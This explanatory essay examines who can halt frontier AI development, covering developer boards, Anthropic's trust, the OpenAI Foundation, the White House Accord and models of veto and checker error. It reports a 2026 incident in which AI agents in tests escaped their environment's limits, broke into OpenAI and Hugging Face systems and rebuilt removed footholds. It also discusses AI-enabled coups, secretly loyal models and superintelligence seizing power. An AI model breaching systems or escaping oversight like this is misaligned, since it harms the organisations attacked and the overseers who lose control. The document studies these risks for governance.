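# Divided power, public authority and brakes on AI development

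## Who decides about frontier AI today

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. Training such a model takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies do it, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Many people in the field expect these companies' work to lead to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. That expectation is why the companies' internal arrangements have become a matter of public policy.

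A developer makes four decisions about each model: whether to train it, whether to use it internally before release (for instance to write code or run experiments), whether to release it, and whether to withdraw it after release. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the copies. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep running it.

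Decisions about using AI systems internally may turn out to matter more than decisions about releasing them, although public argument tends to center on release. Internal use matters because it allows recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. A developer could pursue such a plan for some time without releasing anything, and a rule that applies only at release would not cover that work.

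### Building, checking and stopping

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates three abilities that people often confuse: building a system, checking it and stopping it. Companies build the systems and make the decisions about them. Outside evaluators can inspect systems and warn of problems, but it is much harder to find anyone outside the companies with stop power, the authority to forbid, suspend or reverse a model's training, internal use or release. One form of stop power is a veto point, a person or body that must consent before a decision takes effect. Another is a brake, a rule or order that slows or halts development or deployment, either automatically or when someone invokes it.

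Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard for control requires that identifiable people be able to notice a serious problem, contest the decision, and halt or limit what follows while that still makes a difference. Those people must also answer for failing to act. A working off switch meets only part of this standard, because somebody still needs the information, independence and time to decide to use it.

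Rosenbacke and colleagues then put three questions to everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses these systems. Who inside the organization can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside the organization checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A proper answer includes a named person, a date, a figure that others can measure, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather a company admit that it has never stopped anything than describe its procedures.

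In the autumn of 2026, there were only limited answers to the question of who could stop or slow frontier AI. Inside a developer, executives can stop a model and a board can overrule the executives. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that no developer has yet described an outsider who could stop something, such as a training run above a compute threshold (a quantity of computing operations past which a duty applies). Their objection is fair about evaluators but too strong about outsiders in general, since governments have legal powers over some models and a charitable foundation controls OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, but Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic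 will not slow down alone.

### What developers decide for themselves

Frontier AI developers govern themselves mainly through voluntary safety frameworks, in which they publicly promise which dangerous capabilities they will look for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Wang's *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), the policy relies on capability thresholds, risk reports and executive approval, with external review in some cases.

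There is a serious case for leaving the decision with developers, who know their training process and test methods better than anyone else, see dangerous capabilities first, and can act before those capabilities spread. Wang accepts this for the most dangerous capabilities, but objects that a developer has "authority without consequence" when it also rules on how a bank or a hospital may use a model, because it knows little of the contracts, local law and approval chains involved and does not bear most of the results. Wang, whose paper promotes a system for recording and approving individual AI actions, would therefore give the final say over each action to the organization that takes it. This would settle much less about training than about use, since a hospital that can refuse to let a model change a prescription still has no say in whether the developer trains the next model.

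A company that writes its own framework can also rewrite it, or reassign the people who apply it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers one such dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks from its models in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. The public learned of any change from a newspaper, after the fact.

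The board oversees the executives and, in most companies, can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, for not being "consistently candid" with its members. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. The dispute was over trust between the board and its chief executive, so it is poor evidence about what would happen if a board tried to halt a particular model. It is better evidence about formal authority in general, because the directors had the legal power to make the decision but could not enforce it once staff and investors refused to go along.

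### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has tried to address investor pressure through its corporate charter. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. The company also created a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and rules meant to keep them from having any financial interest in the company.

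According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, the trust owns a single share of a special class, Class T, with which it can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share carries no vote on other stockholder business and no claim on profits. In the filing, Anthropic also expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a release, the trust would therefore have to persuade or replace its directors, who would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. That could work over weeks, but it is a clumsy way to interrupt a training run.

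*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter as it stood shortly before the listing, found that the company had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. It also found that the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven board seats but had filled only three. One of its directors had resigned in May, and in early October the trust had still not named a successor. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the company's chief executive and president, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

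The founders' power comes from another single share, Class F, held by a company that all seven of them own. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything stockholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic told prospective investors that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the founders could lose this control. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days, the share disappears. New stock cannot dilute it, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares.

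Public shareholders would not quickly gain control of Anthropic even after the founders' share lapsed. According to a Reuters report of October 2026 in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Reuters also found that Anthropic is using an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominations and governance committee, which the exchange would otherwise expect to be independent. A separate board committee covers safety and risk, and its two members in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

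It is harder to establish who could remove the trust itself. Its trustees elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an early account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes a supermajority of stockholders as a check on the trustees. The plan was for the required majority to grow as the technology became more powerful. Days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still called the trust opaque and its terms undisclosed. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold another class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on limited matters.

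If that reading is correct, it matters more than the headline figure of 50.1 percent, because the company's leaders could defeat the trust with the support of their staff. The trust exists to restrain those leaders when safety and profit conflict. OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote. Mowshowitz also judges that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. In October, its four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

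### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and still has one at the top. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, on conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them for as long as it holds a special class of stock called Class N. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its 26 percent economic stake in the company and keep control of the board.

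On paper this gives the Foundation more direct authority over models than Anthropic's trust has. The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they make decisions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, regards this as the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general won, because it forbids directors to weigh investors' returns in these decisions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the group, and under the 2025 agreements it can require changes up to and including a halt to a model's release. This is stop power in the full sense, although it applies most clearly to release.

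The Foundation's 11 directors would have to use it, but nine of them also sit on the company's board, according to a count by critics in the *OpenAI Report Card*. Those nine oversee themselves. As Foundation directors they owe loyalty to the charitable mission, while as company directors they answer for a business that is seeking a higher valuation. One of the two who sit only on the Foundation's board is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding such a director. The Foundation also gave him a seat on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

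No shareholder can vote the Foundation's directors out. The Foundation could weaken itself by giving up its Class N stock. The attorneys general can hold it to its promises, and so can some litigants who have gone to court over its charitable purpose. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop nobody has exercised or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and it would be hard to test one in a committee most of whose members sit on both boards.

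### Donors

Philanthropists pay for much of the research on AI safety and for some of the groups that test models. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has long been among the largest of these funders. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A donor can decide which dangers get studied, and can end a grant if the work disappoints. Donors can't block a model this way, but they can influence what everyone else knows, including the boards and officials who have some power to act.

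Funding also affects overseers' independence. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to pay into a common fund under an independent administrator, so that no company pays its own examiners directly. They want to reduce the risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. Philanthropy could be another way to avoid capture, though donors and developers may be becoming less separate. Anthropic has put about 5 percent of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, and each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported as likely before the listing, the fund's stock would be worth about $75 billion. If much of this money goes to safety research and evaluation, many of the people who scrutinize Anthropic will depend on its share price for funding, whatever the donors intend.

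### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

These arrangements came under strain in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past the limits on their environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorized activity in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. In between, OpenAI removed part of what the agents had set up, and the agents rebuilt it within days of the tests restarting. This account comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who summarize a brief by a scientific panel that the United Nations General Assembly set up.

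Several people could have intervened. The engineers saw the first signs. Managers could have kept the tests suspended, and executives could have ordered a wider review in May. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began to break into outside systems. The Foundation's committee had authority over safety practices, but it could act only on the information that reached it. Hugging Face could defend its own machines but had no say over OpenAI's tests.

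So the main failure was that, for about two months, the people with the fullest access did not understand that they needed to stop the tests. OpenAI had the power to do so throughout. An outside supervisor with the right to order a halt would have faced the same puzzling signals, though perhaps with less reason to explain them away. The harm came during training and testing, before any decision to release, so a veto that applied only at release would have come too late.

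OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which its models had also gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

### The White House Accord

The American government's response was to ask the companies to supervise themselves more thoroughly. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" that same day. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control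 that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
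3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, although according to its text, laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

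The accord's supporters described it differently. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Huang argued that safety does not conflict with innovation because it is how a company earns trust. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". It does offer something to build on. Its first layer applies during training, so unlike a promise about releases alone, it would cover the kind of testing in which OpenAI's agents got loose.

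Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had argued earlier that month, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, for ensuring that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The four layers support his objection, because the auditor assesses and the board committee follows up, but neither gains any new power to halt a model. A developer could hire an auditor for a narrow review, file the report with its board committee, and continue training without breaking its commitments.

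## Why divide authority, and why not

The White House Accord left the power to halt a model with the companies. Many proposals would give part of that power to legislatures, agencies, courts or outside evaluators, and their supporters offer four main reasons. First, a decision that affects everyone should belong to the public. Second, people are not free while someone else can interfere in their lives at will. Third, whoever holds undivided power may use it to take over. Fourth, several decision-makers can catch a mistake that one would miss. Each reason faces a serious objection, and an arrangement that addresses one well can do badly on another.

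### Legitimacy and expertise

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do any mental task at least as well as a typical person. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, argue that AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, and that a few people at a few companies are choosing to build it on everyone else's behalf. A board of directors cannot represent everyone affected, however public-spirited its members. Lazar and Pascal also think the public debate starts too late, because it covers guardrails but not whether to build AGI at all. They point to human cloning as a technology that societies have held back.

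Some developers have asked members of the public how AI should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this, but they distinguish democratic input from democratic control, since a company that invites comments still picks the questions and decides which answers to use. They expect the public interest to conflict with investors' returns in many decisions, such as the choice of training data. They expect returns to take priority once a company has taken tens of billions of dollars, whatever its corporate structure, and they cite OpenAI's 2023 crisis as an example. That board's decision collapsed quickly, which supports their view but is weaker evidence about the OpenAI Foundation's newer powers.

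A developer that takes safety seriously may make better decisions than any public body. Its staff understand the model, and they may be more cautious than a legislature that wants economic growth or military advantage. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reviews the long philosophical debate over whether superior knowledge entitles anyone to rule, with very capable AI in mind. Jason Brennan thinks that voters' incompetence justifies restricting who can take part in politics. But David Estlund argues that expertise alone does not give experts authority over others. A doctor may know what a patient should do and still have no right to order it. Hélène Landemore questions whether experts would decide better, because a group of people who think differently and deliberate together can outperform individual experts.

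Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers a better argument for leaving decisions with careful developers. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate when people who follow its directions act better on reasons they already have. They need not understand how it reached its decisions, but they must be able to judge its record. A developer controls most of the evidence about that record. Outsiders could not weigh the early signs of the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, for example. So even this argument requires someone else to have the power to inspect developers.

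Democracies hand some decisions to experts. Rost explains that central banks are independent because politicians are always tempted to stimulate the economy now and deal with inflation later. In return, central bankers publish their minutes, testify to legislatures and depend on politicians for reappointment. Legislators with a few staff economists can also tell whether inflation is on target. No legislature gave frontier AI developers their authority in this way, and there is no similarly simple public measure of whether a model is safe.

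### Freedom from domination

Philip Pettit, whose work Rost also uses, defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's life unchecked, even if they never do. The usual example is a slave who remains unfree even though the master is kind. On this view, the people who depend on a developer's models need a way to contest the founders' decisions and get them reversed, even if the founders mean well.

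The same reasoning applies to an AI system that looks after people. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* considers, with deep uncertainty, a future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. *All Watched Over* (2026), by an AI safety researcher, likens such a system to a parent and then to a benevolent dictator. It concludes that "no one entity should be in charge", including a government, a safety-conscious company or a well-behaved AI. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) reach a similar position through constitutional theory. They treat some AI systems as a fourth holder of power, alongside people, states and enterprises, and want each of the four to check the others. Their claim is about what the systems do and doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious or counts as a person.

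But a public that controls AI can dominate people too. A majority could order developers to build surveillance tools against a minority, or to withhold useful systems from it. In *The Federalist 51*, written during the debate over ratifying the United States Constitution, James Madison (1788) saw only two remedies for oppressive majorities. One was a power independent of the majority, as in hereditary and self-appointed governments. He called this "a precarious security", because such a power might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. Anthropic's self-appointing Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small body of this type. The other remedy, which Madison preferred, was a society with so many separate interests that an oppressive majority would rarely form.

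Madison's preferred remedy is an argument for several overseers that answer to different groups of people, and against a single national AI regulator. But having several overseers isn't enough to secure freedom. Courts, the European Parliament and member states all review the European Commission, the unelected body that proposes and enforces European Union law. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix, whom Rost cites, argue that the union still has a democratic deficit because it lacks effective political contestation. An AI regulator with five supervisory committees but no organized opposition could have the same weakness.

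### Seizure of power and the single project

Madison did not expect officials to be virtuous. The Constitution gives the members of each branch the legal means and personal motives to resist the others, so that ambition counteracts ambition. For this to work, members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of another and not depend on them for pay. The OpenAI Foundation does poorly on the first condition, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

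AI may make it easier to seize power because it can replace people whose cooperation a plotter would otherwise need. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* argues that once models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos are widespread, a small group with limited expertise could hack and disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment, so a coup would need fewer participants. This is a forecast, and defenders will have the same models. But it identifies a safeguard that constitutions have never had to spell out, which is that past coups needed many people to go along, and any of them could refuse.

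*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, examines how this danger changes if the United States and its allies merge their AI companies into a single project. Forethought expects that the merged project could more easily keep the best systems for itself, since no competitor would force it to sell them. It would also be easier to give AI systems secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes them serve a particular person, because fewer outside experts could detect it. And the project would probably work so closely with the government that the two would become a single center of power.

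A single project is attractive because it could end a race. Competing companies have a reason to cut back on safety work, and a merger would remove that reason among American companies. Pooling their computing power might also put the United States far enough ahead of China to have time to pause between human-level and superintelligent AI, when safety research would be especially valuable. A single project might protect its model weights better too, with one set of defenses and the government's best security.

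Forethought doubts several steps of this argument. China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to slow American work, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could slow a large official project. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause even with a comfortable lead. The weights might be harder to steal, but they would also be a more tempting target. Competition also benefits safety, because rivals scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

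Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. That conclusion depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) below 10 percent, and they accept that a larger risk could outweigh the danger of a coup. Someone who thinks AI will probably escape control unless everyone slows down has a much stronger reason to want one project. But the strength of that reason still depends on whether the project would slow down, and nobody outside it could make it do so.

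One of Forethought's suggestions is a middle course in which several companies keep developing AI, but each needs a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. This would concentrate the veto while leaving the technology spread among the companies. The body would have no models of its own to use in a coup. It could still favor one company over another, so its members would also need checks.

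A more fundamental objection is that no legal arrangement can restrain whoever controls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds such a system and that the head of the program decides to take power. The president sends the army, but the AI defeats it, and the program ignores the law that Congress passes. The essay allows two ways to avoid this outcome. AI might improve slowly, with control of each generation spread widely enough that the next one cannot overpower it, or the AI itself might refuse orders that violate people's liberties. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the related possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice.

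One reader of the essay on liberal democracy replied that it assumes a clean victory by a single group, although many groups in rival countries are developing AI at once. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not turn it into stable rule. Data centers need electricity and staff from the country around them, and people inside an organization often leak, defect or sabotage when their leaders try to seize power. These are good reasons to doubt that takeover is the default outcome. But most of them weaken as AI takes over the work of people who might refuse, so checks on a developer are likely to be most effective while it still needs other people's cooperation.

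### Correcting mistakes without paralysis

Even honest, well-meaning people make mistakes. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, attributes this partly to limited time and effort, which prevent people from extracting everything relevant from the information available. As a result, some bad projects go ahead and some good ones are turned down. A second person who looks at a decision independently may notice what the first missed.

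This benefit requires the second person to check the same decision as the first, rather than handle a different part of the job. Rost recounts that before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, national authorities each supervised their own banks and nobody supervised the risk to the whole system. An AI regime could make the same mistake if three separate agencies examined biological risks, hacking and labor effects, and none could act on a model that was a moderate concern to all three.

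The usual objection to adding checks is that nothing will get done. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of when this happens. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The United States has three, because the House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree to a new law.

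The theory treats policies as points on a map. Each veto player has a favorite point and prefers any policy closer to it than the status quo. These policies fill a circle around the favorite point, with the status quo on its edge. A change can pass only if it lies where all the players' circles overlap. Adding a veto player can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it, and it also tends to shrink as the players' favorite points move apart. Tsebelis uses this to explain why Bill Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while smaller changes later passed. Removing vetoes can make change easier. European Community governments once decided by unanimity, so each had a veto. After the Single European Act of 1987 introduced majority voting, they passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market within five years.

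Some veto players don't make policy harder to change. If one player's preferred policy lies directly between those of two others, any change that both of the others want will suit that player too. Tsebelis says that the others "absorb" this player. For example, a French president from the same party as the parliamentary majority makes a decree little harder to pass, but a president from the opposition can block it.

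Tsebelis does not call stability good or bad, because that depends on whether one likes the status quo. For AI, it also depends on what the law treats as the status quo. An additional veto protects the developer if training is allowed unless several bodies agree to stop it, but acts as a brake if training requires approval from all of them. Anthropic's structure is the first kind, because its trust can stop a model only through other people. Proposals to give more people a say in AI governance therefore need to specify whose consent is required for what. Additional vetoes also slow decisions, which matters when AI capabilities grow within months.

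The power to halt everything is drastic, and whoever holds it may not use it well. Madison considered giving the president an absolute veto over laws but feared that presidents would use it without "the requisite firmness" in ordinary times and abuse it in extraordinary ones. Lesser powers, such as a short suspension or a demand for further tests, might see more use. The weakest alternative is to let a body object without being able to block anything. National parliaments in the European Union can make the Commission review a proposal if enough of them object within eight weeks. Twelve forced a review in 2012 of a proposed regulation on the right to strike and other collective action, and the Commission withdrew it. But according to Rost, the Commission attributed the withdrawal to a lack of support among governments, so the objections may have succeeded only because the proposal was already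 failing.

### A simple model of several checkers

The trade-off between blocking too much and approving too much can be quantified. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) showed that the way an organization connects its decision makers affects how their individual errors add up. It compared hierarchies, where a project must win approval at each level, with polyarchies, where any of several units can approve it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees, and worked out the best size for each kind of organization and how much agreement a committee should require.

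Suppose that a checker approves a safe model with probability *a* and a dangerous model with probability *b*. A good checker has a high *a* and a low *b*. If *n* checkers with the same *a* and *b* examine each model, make their mistakes independently, and must all agree, a safe model passes with probability *a*ⁿ and a dangerous one with probability *b*ⁿ. If one approval is enough, the probabilities are 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ and 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ. If at least two of three checkers must approve, they are 3*a*² − 2*a*³ and 3*b*² − 2*b*³.

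The table uses *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.20. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real evaluator.

| Rule | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|
| One checker decides | 95.0% | 20.0% |
| All three must agree | 85.7% | 0.8% |
| Two of three must agree | 99.3% | 10.4% |
| Any one of three is enough | 99.99% | 48.8% |

The two-of-three rule approves fewer dangerous models and blocks fewer safe ones than a single checker does. Requiring all three checkers to agree stops nearly every dangerous model, but it also blocks one safe model in seven, and that share grows with the number of checkers. If ten checkers all had to agree, they would approve only about 60 percent of safe models.

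The choice between unanimity and the two-of-three rule depends on how many models are dangerous and how much harm they do. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. Unanimity then blocks about 12 more safe models and about one more dangerous model than the two-of-three rule. It is the better rule if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 13 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, that threshold rises to about 140 times. The harm from a model that could help someone start a pandemic might far exceed either threshold, while the harm from one that gives poor tax advice would not. This is a reason to require unanimity for a short list of extreme dangers and use a more permissive rule for the rest.

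Developers can also resubmit a rejected model. If a developer submits the same dangerous model up to three times and the checkers judge it afresh each time, the chance that they approve it is 28 percent under the two-of-three rule and 2.4 percent under unanimity. The checkers can close this loophole by keeping their earlier findings and requiring the developer to show what it has changed.

### Competing developers and the unilateralist's curse

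Today's competing developers resemble the last row of the table. Each has its own internal checks, but a dangerous kind of model is released if any one of them approves it. If each of five developers wrongly approves it at the same illustrative rate of 20 percent, the chance that at least one will go ahead is 67 percent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study this problem in general terms. They imagine *N* people who can each take some action alone. All want the common good, but each estimates the action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In one of their examples, the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates. A single person would then act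 about 16 percent of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent.

Groups often judge better than individuals. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that when people are more often right than wrong and their errors are independent, a larger group's combined judgment is more reliable. The unilateralist's curse arises because the most optimistic person decides in place of the group, and that person's likely error grows with the size of the group. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 because they would provide some hunting and "a touch of home". Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

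The problem is worse when a decision can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights. Commercial rivalry also makes it worse than the paper's model implies, because everyone in that model is altruistic. But developers don't all face the same yes-or-no choice at the same moment, and they can learn from seeing a rival's model cause trouble. The 67 percent figure therefore illustrates how the risk accumulates and is not a forecast.

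People who know about the curse can partly avoid it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person ask what it would mean to be the only one in favor. If everyone else has considered the matter and declined, the lone optimist has probably made a mistake. Sensible bidders at an auction make a similar adjustment, because the winner has often overestimated the item's value. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, and that people who understand their own fallibility act more cautiously. But a developer that expects a rival to go ahead anyway gains little from such caution, whereas a shared veto would restrain all developers at once.

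*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes in its title that unilateral action is a problem. This view has some merit, because people also expose wrongdoing without permission. An engineer who publishes evidence of a suppressed danger acts unilaterally, and a rule requiring colleagues' consent would protect anyone who wanted to hide it. It therefore makes sense to require broad agreement before training or releasing a dangerous model, but to let any one person raise an alarm.

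Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. When any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and too many good actions fail. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may be honest misjudgments that the rest of the council does not share. Giving five agencies a veto over every model would replace a bias toward action with a bias against it.

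### When checkers fail together

All of these figures assume that checkers make mistakes independently. If three checkers run the same test, a dangerous model that passes one will pass all three, so requiring unanimity would still approve 20 percent of dangerous models, the same as a single checker. Partial overlap also weakens the safeguard. If the three give a shared answer half of the time and judge independently the other half, unanimity approves 10.4 percent of dangerous models, 13 times the figure for full independence. If they share an answer only a tenth of the time, the figure is still 2.7 percent, more than three times as high as with full independence.

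Shared funding could have a similar effect. Three evaluators with different tests might all hesitate to report a problem if they relied on the same donor or hoped for contracts from the same developer. This follows from the arithmetic and is not a finding about existing evaluators, but it gives a modern reason for the separate appointments and pay that Madison insisted on. An extra evaluator with the same funder and methods as the others resembles one of Tsebelis's absorbed players, because requiring its consent changes nothing.

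Among competing developers, shared errors lower the risk instead of raising it. If five developers all relied on the same test, at least one would go ahead with a dangerous model 20 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if their errors were independent. A common minimum test for developers could therefore reduce risk, as long as the outside checkers used different tests.

The hardest case is a model so capable that none of its overseers can understand it. Rost argues that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. This keeps different checks separate. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders if its answers are poor. These checks all depend on somebody being able to evaluate what the bank does, so they weaken together when overseers lose that ability.

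Rost's main example is an AI system with governing powers, but the argument also applies to any system whose abilities grow faster than people's tools for interpreting it. In the checker model, *b* would rise toward *a* as dangerous systems became harder to tell from safe ones. Once *a* and *b* were equal, no voting rule could distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. If both were 0.95, three checkers who all had to agree would approve 85.7 percent of dangerous systems.

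There are several replies, some from Rost. People may be unable to follow an AI's reasoning because they lack the tools to see it, which better research could fix, or because the reasoning is beyond human minds altogether. Only the second problem would be permanent, and nobody has shown that future systems must have it. Rost also notes that weaker supervisors have had partial success in overseeing stronger models. Several AI systems with different objectives could also check one another, which would remove the single point of failure. Lazar and Pascal reject this as a full answer because democratic control requires people to be in charge. Such an arrangement would also be vulnerable to shared errors if the systems had similar training.

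A narrower mandate might also help, limiting an AI system to areas where people can judge its results without understanding its reasoning, as legislators judge a central bank by inflation. Such a limit is easier to write into law than to maintain, because lawmakers who see the system do well in one area will want to use it in others, and in a crisis the system may exceed its mandate and win approval afterward.

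Critics could also object that the argument is circular, since Rost tests superintelligence against democratic standards that assume people can understand their rulers. Rost answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so they are not designed to fail everything. That is a fair defense of the method, but it will not persuade someone who thinks good results alone can justify authority. Even that person, though, needs some way to tell whether the results are good.

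Refusing a model also takes less understanding than approving one. A checker who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous can decline to approve it, which is enough to stop it if the law puts the burden of proof on the developer. The drawback is that safe models must also wait, perhaps for years, until someone finds a way to examine them. This approach fits a condition in Rost's framework that people with the power to override an AI must be able to use it without needing abilities greater than their own. An evaluator who must prove that a model is dangerous will fail that condition sooner than one who only has to find the developer's evidence inadequate.

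## Duties set by legislatures

A legislature can decide whether developers must prove that a model is safe or officials must prove that it is dangerous. California's law on frontier AI, whose approach New York and Illinois have since followed, requires developers to write down how they manage extreme risks, publish the result and keep to it, but it doesn't require either side to prove its case. How much such a law achieves depends on whom it covers, what it makes them do, who can punish them, and how it changes as AI changes.

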